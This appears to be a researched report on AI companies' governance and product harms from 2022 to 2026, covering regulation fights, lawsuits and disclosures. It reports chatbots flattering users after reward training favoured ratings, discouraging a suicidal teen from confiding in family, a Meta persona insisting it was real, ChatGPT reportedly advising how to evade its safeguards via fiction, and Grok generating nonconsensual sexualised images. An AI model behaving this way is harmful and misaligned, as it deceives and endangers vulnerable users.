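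A draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress leaked in October. It would have treated models as frontier systems if their training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single calculations). 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports Sacks's objection that this would eventually catch much smaller firms. He was right about the arithmetic, because if the price of computing halves every two years, a training run that costs $60 million today will cost $15 million in four years, and many more companies will exceed the threshold. Congress could respond by raising it.

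Supporters of regulation disliked the bill too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged it stronger than a rival bill in some ways and weaker in others. It might have been no better than having no bill, he thought, because it would have overridden so much state law. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft didn't include everything the company wanted, partly because the ideas about pacing were so new. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answered that people circulate the bill they are asking for.

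### Testing the charge of capture

On 30 November 2026, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release, the labs made new proposals for governing AI, which *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes. Amodei published an outline for legislation and wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI asked for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Hassabis endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact to keep humans in control. Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, said there was "no path forward without regulation".

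Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", arguing that its fixed costs would be manageable for big labs with a single family of models but not for the many small custom models that businesses use. Whether he is right depends on the proposal.

| Proposal | Cost to Anthropic | Cost to a small developer, if the law covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments, tests and audits | Low, since it already does much of this | High for its size |
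| Evaluators inside the lab | Low to moderate, since it has begun | High for its size |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build the next | High | Low, until it nears the frontier |
| Government power to block training or release | High | Low, until it nears the frontier |

The first two rows fit the charge of capture fairly well, though the last two don't, and lawmakers could address the charge by exempting small developers. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's business plan depends on using AI to build better AI, and it told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed. A compulsory wait would slow that work. A leading lab does gain something from a rule that makes its rivals wait too, but they could use its waiting time to catch up.

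In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026), a critic of technology companies' manifestos, believes that Amodei means what he says but thinks his good intentions are giving way to his commercial ambitions. Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf judged Amodei "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf also doubts that evaluators with desks at Anthropic would stay independent, because if they earn far less than the engineers beside them, they'll eventually apply for the engineers' jobs. He thinks bank supervisors stay independent because they have a government's power behind them.

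That criticism was strong in September, but Amodei's later proposals partly address it, since he wants Congress to require the evaluators. Karpf was less fair to write that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself, because even the first essay asked governments to impose the evaluators on other labs. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants regulation but warns against letting Anthropic and OpenAI design it. He and Sacks can both be right about who shouldn't write the rules, because a law can burden start-ups and still be too lenient on large companies.

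OpenAI's proposal is less specific. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman argue that the wish to empower people is a reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. Downes (2026) quotes their call for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and says this amounts to "saying there are no limits". That is too harsh, since Altman and Brockman also want labs to prove their safeguards before passing each threshold. But a company that helps decide how the limits change will rarely exceed them.

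The labs' main reply to the charge of self-interest is that they have already made sacrifices for caution. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead, and he opposes a full pause because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. VandeHei and Allen report that Anthropic recently pushed back its release schedule and delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. They also report that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their strongest unreleased models can no longer be released safely, and that some want to stop training new ones. At Facebook, private warnings usually expressed more concern than public statements did, while the AI labs' leaders are at least saying in public some of what their staff say in private.

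Losing six weeks matters in a fast race, but it is a small loss compared with the danger Amodei describes. Mowshowitz also reads the share filing as meaning that Anthropic will accept evaluators on its own but won't seriously slow down unless the whole industry does. Meta took a similar approach to its advertisers, verifying the identity of all of them only where the law required it. But Meta wrote a playbook for delaying such laws, while Anthropic is asking Congress for legislation, which had not passed as of early December 2026.

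## 2022 to 2026: Harm from AI products, and what the companies knew

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Anyone could use it for free, and hundreds of millions of people soon did. Some of the harm that followed came from misuse by people who wanted indecent pictures or stolen data. Ordinary conversation also caused harm, a risk the forecasters of 2018 had overlooked.

### How ChatGPT became too flattering

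OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company designed ChatGPT's default personality "to reflect our mission" and to be useful, supportive and respectful. By April 2025, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. On 25 April OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT‑4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model told people what they wanted to hear, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Users posted conversations in which it congratulated people for giving up psychiatric medication.

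OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the flattery in unusual detail. OpenAI trains its models to give answers that score well on several "reward signals". The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A user asks whether she should quit her job to sell umbrellas for dogs. An honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on the signal from users, while a flattering answer scores 5 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, by 7.2 to 5.8. If it counts for half, the flattering answer scores higher, by 7 to 6, and the model learns to flatter. Facebook's 2018 ranking had a similar weakness.

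OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before launch:

| Check | What it found | Effect on the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of skills and behaviour | Generally good results | In favour |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the new version | In favour, and decisive |
| Conversations between expert testers and the model | Some testers thought it "felt" slightly off | Overruled |
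| Safety tests able to block a launch | Mostly covered harm by malicious users | No objection |
| A launch test for sycophancy | OpenAI did not have one | None |

*The New York Times* reported in November 2025 that people given the new version in the trial had also been more likely to come back to ChatGPT each day.

The harm was foreseeable. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic showed that people sometimes prefer a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one, so training on their preferences can teach a model to flatter. OpenAI had foreseen the harm in general terms. In its August 2024 safety report on GPT-4o, it discussed the risk that users would come to rely on the model emotionally, and its staff had talked about sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while".

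It is less clear that OpenAI discounted the risk. A tester's sense that something is slightly off is weak evidence, and most companies would let a successful trial outweigh it. But the evidence was weak partly because OpenAI had discussed the problem without adding a test for it to the launch process. OpenAI concluded that launching had been "the wrong call". It began withdrawing the update on 28 April, published its explanation on 2 May and promised to let doubts about a model's behaviour block future launches. Facebook, by comparison, took more than a year to stop rewarding angry reactions after its data scientists had confirmed the harm. However, OpenAI chose what to include in its account and wrote it only after users had made the problem public.

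When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o altogether that August, so many users protested that the company brought it back for paying customers within days. Many had found the model warm and helpful. Their attachment is evidence both of that benefit and of the emotional reliance OpenAI had worried about a year earlier.

### Lawsuits over suicides

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death, and that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm without anyone intervening. The automatic flags weaken any claim that OpenAI couldn't have known he was in danger, since it had built a system to detect that, but they don't show that a person at the company foresaw his death.

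OpenAI denied responsibility. It told the court that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken its terms of use by bypassing its safeguards. This defence treats his death as a result of misuse, but a suicidal teenager isn't a bad actor trying to harm others. A company that offers the public a sympathetic listener should expect some users to be desperate. On the day the parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. The public record doesn't show when its staff first learned this.

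That October OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million users, that is about 1.2 million people a week. Counting deaths among users can't establish what ChatGPT caused, because at the worldwide suicide rate of roughly nine per 100,000, about 72,000 of any 800 million people would die by suicide each year anyway. The transcripts are better evidence because they record what the chatbot told a particular person and when.

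Chatbots may also prevent some deaths. Bethanie Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion chatbot, and 30 of them volunteered that it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. These are self-reports without a comparison group. A company could still reasonably take them seriously, but they don't justify failing to fix a weakness in long conversations.

Google and Character.AI, a start-up that offers chatbots with invented personalities, agreed in January 2026 to settle with several families, including the mother of a 14-year-old boy in Florida. More suits against OpenAI followed. A Canadian mother sued the company and Sam Altman on 11 June, according to The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026). CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* describes her claim that the chatbot's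 design led to her daughter's death. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits on 16 October, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, counted more than 30 earlier cases over suicides, shootings and other harms to users of AI chatbots, most of them involving ChatGPT. Florida also sued OpenAI in June, arguing that the company had marketed ChatGPT as safe for children without warning of its dangers, a claim similar to those New Mexico won against Meta. Settlements and complaints do not establish whether the chatbots caused these harms, but they do lead to demands for internal records, which have been scarce so far.

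### What Meta let its chatbots say to children

Mark Zuckerberg said in April 2025 that most people have far fewer friends than they would like, and that chatbots would probably add to human relationships rather than replace them. Meta had put its chatbots where people message their friends on Facebook and Instagram, and made them available to users aged 13 and over.

Meta had received at least one outside warning by then. In a letter published by his office, US Senator Edward Markey reminds Zuckerberg of his own 2023 warning that chatbots were a serious threat to privacy and safety, "especially for minors". Markey complains that Meta disregarded the request he made then.

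In August 2025 Reuters revealed an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". According to Reuters, staff and contractors used it as a guide when building and training the company's chatbots. The standards allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", though not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. A chatbot could also give false medical information, because Meta did not require the information to be accurate. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards.

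These standards record a decision and the departments that approved it, whereas Andrew Bosworth's "The Ugly" was one executive's argument. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone called the passages about children "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", and Meta removed them after Reuters asked about them. Someone wrote those passages, and the staff who trained the chatbots had them as instructions, even if Stone is right that they contradicted other rules and some of the people who approved the document did not read every page.

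Reuters also reported on Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man in New Jersey who had been easily confused since a stroke. On Facebook Messenger he met "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona that Meta had created. It flirted with him, repeatedly told him it was real and gave him an address in New York. In March 2025 he hurried out in the dark to catch a train there, fell and died of his injuries. Meta declined to comment on his death. Its standards didn't restrict chatbots from telling users that they were real people or from proposing to meet them. After Meta removed the passages about children, the standards still allowed romantic role-play with adults.

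Wongbandue's death was a design harm, because nobody was using the chatbot to hurt him. The particular accident was hard to predict, but Meta could have expected some confused or lonely people to believe a chatbot that insisted it was real. Joseph Weizenbaum had already seen how attached people became to ELIZA, a far cruder program.

Two people familiar with meetings in 2024 told Reuters that Zuckerberg had scolded managers for moving too cautiously and complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Stronger evidence came out of New Mexico's child safety lawsuit in January 2026. Reuters reported that Meta's head of child safety policy had objected in writing in early 2024 to romantic chatbots with underage personas. In a message that March, an employee wrote that staff had pushed hard for parental controls and that the AI group's managers had refused, saying the decision was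 Zuckerberg's. Stone called the selection of documents misleading and said they showed Zuckerberg wanted explicit chatbots kept away from younger users. Both accounts could be true, because he could have opposed explicit conversations with children and still rejected parental controls.

Meta foresaw the danger to children and, on this evidence, gave it little weight. It suspected that some parents would want to turn the chatbots off, and it could easily have given them a way to do so. In January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters until parental controls were ready.

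### Sexualised images made with Grok

Elon Musk has promoted Grok, xAI's chatbot, as less censored than its rivals. In August 2025 xAI added a "spicy" setting to its video tool, and a journalist at *The Verge* who hadn't asked for nudity found that it produced topless videos of Taylor Swift. That month, the Consumer Federation of America and other groups asked American regulators to investigate.

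In late December xAI made it easy for people on X, formerly Twitter, to have Grok alter photographs that others had posted. Users asked it to undress women and some children, and Grok posted the results publicly, often under the victim's picture. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a sample of 20,000 images and estimated that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group counted images of people in bikinis and underwear, so many would have been legal in many countries, but they could still humiliate the people shown, who hadn't agreed to them.

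Musk said that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. On 9 January 2026 X began allowing only paying subscribers to generate images through Grok's public replies. Less than a week later it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok by then, and Britain's media regulator and the European Commission opened investigations that month.

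Musk's reply is fair only to the extent that users chose their victims. Grok made the pictures itself, which a camera maker doesn't do. Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows* quotes Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor, who made the same distinction about Meta's chatbots. She said that allowing a user to post troubling material is different from producing it.

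This was the most foreseeable of the misuses. Since 2019, when Deeptrace counted fabricated videos and found that most were pornography, anyone releasing an image tool had known that many people would use it to make more. xAI also had its own example from August. CNN reported in January, citing anonymous sources, that Musk had complained inside the company about restrictions on Grok, but no document has confirmed this. The speed of the repair is stronger evidence that xAI discounted the risk. Within two weeks of bad publicity, the company made a fix it could have made before launch, unless it had an undisclosed technical reason for the delay.

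### Tumbler Ridge and the decision not to call the police

Over several days in June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in the small town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, described gun violence to ChatGPT. OpenAI's software flagged her account, staff reviewed it, and the company banned it without telling the police. On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and young half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local school before killing herself.

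The evidence about what happened at OpenAI is of uneven quality:

| Claim | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Software flagged the account and staff considered whether to refer it to the police | OpenAI's letter to the Canadian government |
| About a dozen employees discussed alerting the police | A report in *The Wall Street Journal* |
| Reviewers found a credible threat and advised telling the police | The plaintiffs' complaints |
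| The executives responsible for public relations overruled them | The plaintiffs' belief, which OpenAI denies |

Summaries of the *Journal*'s story disagree about who decided not to alert the police. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* attributes the decision to management, while Fortune (2026) attributes it to the employees themselves. The new complaints name Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, as the likely decision-maker. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told Bond that it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved, and that the investigators report to Kwon himself.

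O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister two weeks after the shooting that staff had not seen "credible and imminent planning" in the account. Some threshold for reporting accounts to the police is necessary. Suppose OpenAI's staff review 10,000 accounts a year for talk of violence, and ten belong to people who will attack someone. If the company reports them all, the police will question 999 other people, such as novelists, gamers and angry teenagers, for each real attacker, and people in trouble may stop confiding in the chatbot. But human reviewers are there to narrow the list. If they did identify this account as a credible threat, the risk of false alarms is a much weaker reason for not reporting it.

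O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user planning violence may not mention a target, means and time. Under the newer rules it would have referred the account. She dated the work with outside experts on these criteria to "several months ago", which would put it before the shooting. OpenAI could then have reviewed the accounts it had already banned for violence, but she doesn't mention that it did. Van Rootselaar had meanwhile opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for catching banned users missed until her name became public.

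OpenAI therefore foresaw that users might plan attacks, and had people looking for such plans. If the plaintiffs are right about the reviewers, it also foresaw violence by this user. Whether it discounted the risk depends on what the reviewers wrote in June 2025, before anyone knew the outcome. Judging the reviewers by Altman's later apology would invite hindsight bias. He said he was "deeply sorry" that OpenAI had not alerted the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to DW.

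OpenAI responded to the first lawsuits, in April, by saying it has "zero tolerance" for the use of its tools in violence and has strengthened its safeguards (NPR, 2026). Thirty more people who were at the school sued on 2 September. Eby blamed OpenAI for walking away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). By November there were 41 suits, including those filed by the province and the school district.

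OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss all the lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports the company's two main arguments, that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots as it protects books and video games, and that OpenAI had no duty to warn the police. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, relies on a California case that requires psychotherapists to protect people their patients threaten, arguing that ChatGPT plays a similar role for some users. OpenAI replied that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

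The free speech argument is relevant to what ChatGPT told Van Rootselaar, which the magazine *Mother Jones* reported included advice on getting around its own safeguards by presenting violence as fiction. The argument is much less relevant to the failure to call the police, because OpenAI's staff made that decision. OpenAI has a better argument that it had no duty to call them, because a court that found such a duty might oblige every company with a chatbot to report its users.

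### AI-assisted cyberattacks in autumn 2026

The labs sell their models as programmers, but a model that can find and fix a software flaw can also help someone exploit it. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop. According to Nippon.com, Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. That is roughly eight times the daily rate, and AI probably played a part in many of the cases. On 5 December the FBI warned that such campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October.

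The forecasts of 2018 and the spying campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025 made this foreseeable. The labs didn't necessarily discount the danger, since they block many requests for help with hacking and ban people they catch. The British agency found that attackers were pairing automated tools with cheap open models, which anyone can download and run without supervision, or with illegally resold access to commercial models. A lab can police its own customers more strictly, but it can't withdraw an open model that another company has released.

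The agency also thought that these were faster and more persistent versions of older attacks, not a new type of attack, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Companies that neglected to update their software share the responsibility. Their customers, whose data the attackers took, had no say in these decisions.

### What labs do that early platforms didn't

AI labs now usually release a major new model with a "system card", a report on its abilities, its risks and the tests it went through. Facebook published no assessment of what might go wrong when it changed how it ranked posts in 2018. OpenAI's procedure includes hiring outsiders to attack a model before launch and checking whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Since 2024, OpenAI has also published regular reports on the scammers and propagandists it has caught.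 Facebook didn't begin publishing enforcement figures and accounts of influence operations until 2018, when it was 14 years old.

The largest labs also have safety frameworks, documents that set out which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. Since January 2026, a California law has required large developers to publish and follow one. Outsiders can check a company's conduct against its framework, which they can seldom do with a mission statement.

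Companies can limit access to a product. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, and decided not to offer it to the public. It gave access to about 50 organisations, including companies that maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic gave up sales, though the announcement also advertised the model's power. Mythos was far harder to copy than GPT-2, so the restriction probably gave defenders some extra months.

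Two months earlier, in February 2026, Anthropic had loosened its best-known commitment. Under the framework it adopted in 2023, it would pause training if its safety measures couldn't keep up with a model's abilities. It replaced that promise with a more conditional one and offered more frequent risk reports in exchange. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead. His reasoning is coherent, since a pause by one careful lab might only give a careless one the lead. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise, and a promise to pause is only useful if the company keeps it even when pausing means falling behind.

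The frameworks also focus on catastrophes and malicious users. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers it tracks under its framework, saying it would handle persuasion through other rules. Ten days later it released the flattering version of GPT-4o. The old category covered political manipulation more than flattery, so keeping it might not have stopped the launch. Still, the timing illustrates how a company can test carefully for biological weapons and have no launch test for flattery.

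### What Musk v. OpenAI disclosed

Most of the public record of OpenAI's early internal discussions comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit. Musk, who had given the nonprofit about $38 million, accused Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of abandoning its charitable mission to enrich themselves. He asked the court to remove both men and undo the company's restructuring. The trial began in Oakland in late April 2026.

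The most quoted evidence was Brockman's private journal. In 2017, when the founders were arguing over whether to create a for-profit company, he asked himself what would take him to a billion dollars. He also wrote that it would be wrong "to steal the non-profit" from Musk by converting it without him. He worried that telling Musk they were committed to the nonprofit would be "a lie" if they changed its form three months later. Brockman testified that his stake in OpenAI was now worth nearly $30 billion.

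OpenAI's tax return for that year still contained the clause about not needing a financial return, while the journal shows that Brockman, one of its leaders, was thinking about his own financial gain. The journal doesn't prove that the mission was insincere, because people who want to be rich can also want to do good, and a man weighing his motives in a diary will write down the bad ones. Brockman's concern about lying also suggests he took the promise seriously.

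Musk's lawyers chose these passages, and OpenAI answered with documents showing that Musk had himself supported a for-profit company in 2017, provided he controlled it, and had later proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, his car company. Both sides had apparently concluded that a charity couldn't raise enough money to compete with Google, but they disagreed about who should be in charge. The financial clause therefore stayed in OpenAI's mission for years after its founders had stopped believing donations would be enough.

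On 18 May the jury found unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict. Musk said he would appeal. The verdict cleared OpenAI of liability, but the jury didn't decide whether the company had betrayed its mission.

### How little of the labs' record is public

Less internal evidence is public about the AI labs than about Meta. The material on Meta includes thousands of pages that Frances Haugen copied, a cache of documents on fraud that Reuters obtained, and evidence from several trials. The material on the labs consists of Musk's evidence, which mostly concerns money and control, some reporting based on unnamed employees, and what the labs have chosen to publish. It includes nothing comparable to the email in which a Meta manager told his team how much revenue it could lose by removing scammers.

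The absence of a damaging memo from the AI labs is weak evidence that they have behaved better, because too little time may have passed for one to become public. ChatGPT turned four in November 2026, and when Facebook was four, in 2008, hardly any of its internal research was public either. Facebook's emails from 2012 were released in 2018, and its 2019 slides about teenage girls in 2021. If the labs' documents take as long to appear, those from ChatGPT's first years will only now be starting to come out.

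The labs also differ in how much they disclose. OpenAI has said publicly that expert testers had doubts about GPT-4o, while xAI has said very little about what its staff expected from Grok, so counting admissions would penalise OpenAI for its candour. Until more records come out, it is safer to compare what the companies did after a warning, such as how soon they withdrew a product, than what their staff wrote.

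On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT, which OpenAI and Altman had fought to keep secret. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that they are due to become public on 8 December, except those about weapons and explosives. The transcripts record what the company's own product told the user, which is a kind of evidence the platforms' critics never had. To learn why nobody at OpenAI called the police, the plaintiffs will also need the messages that its reviewers and managers sent each other in June 2025.
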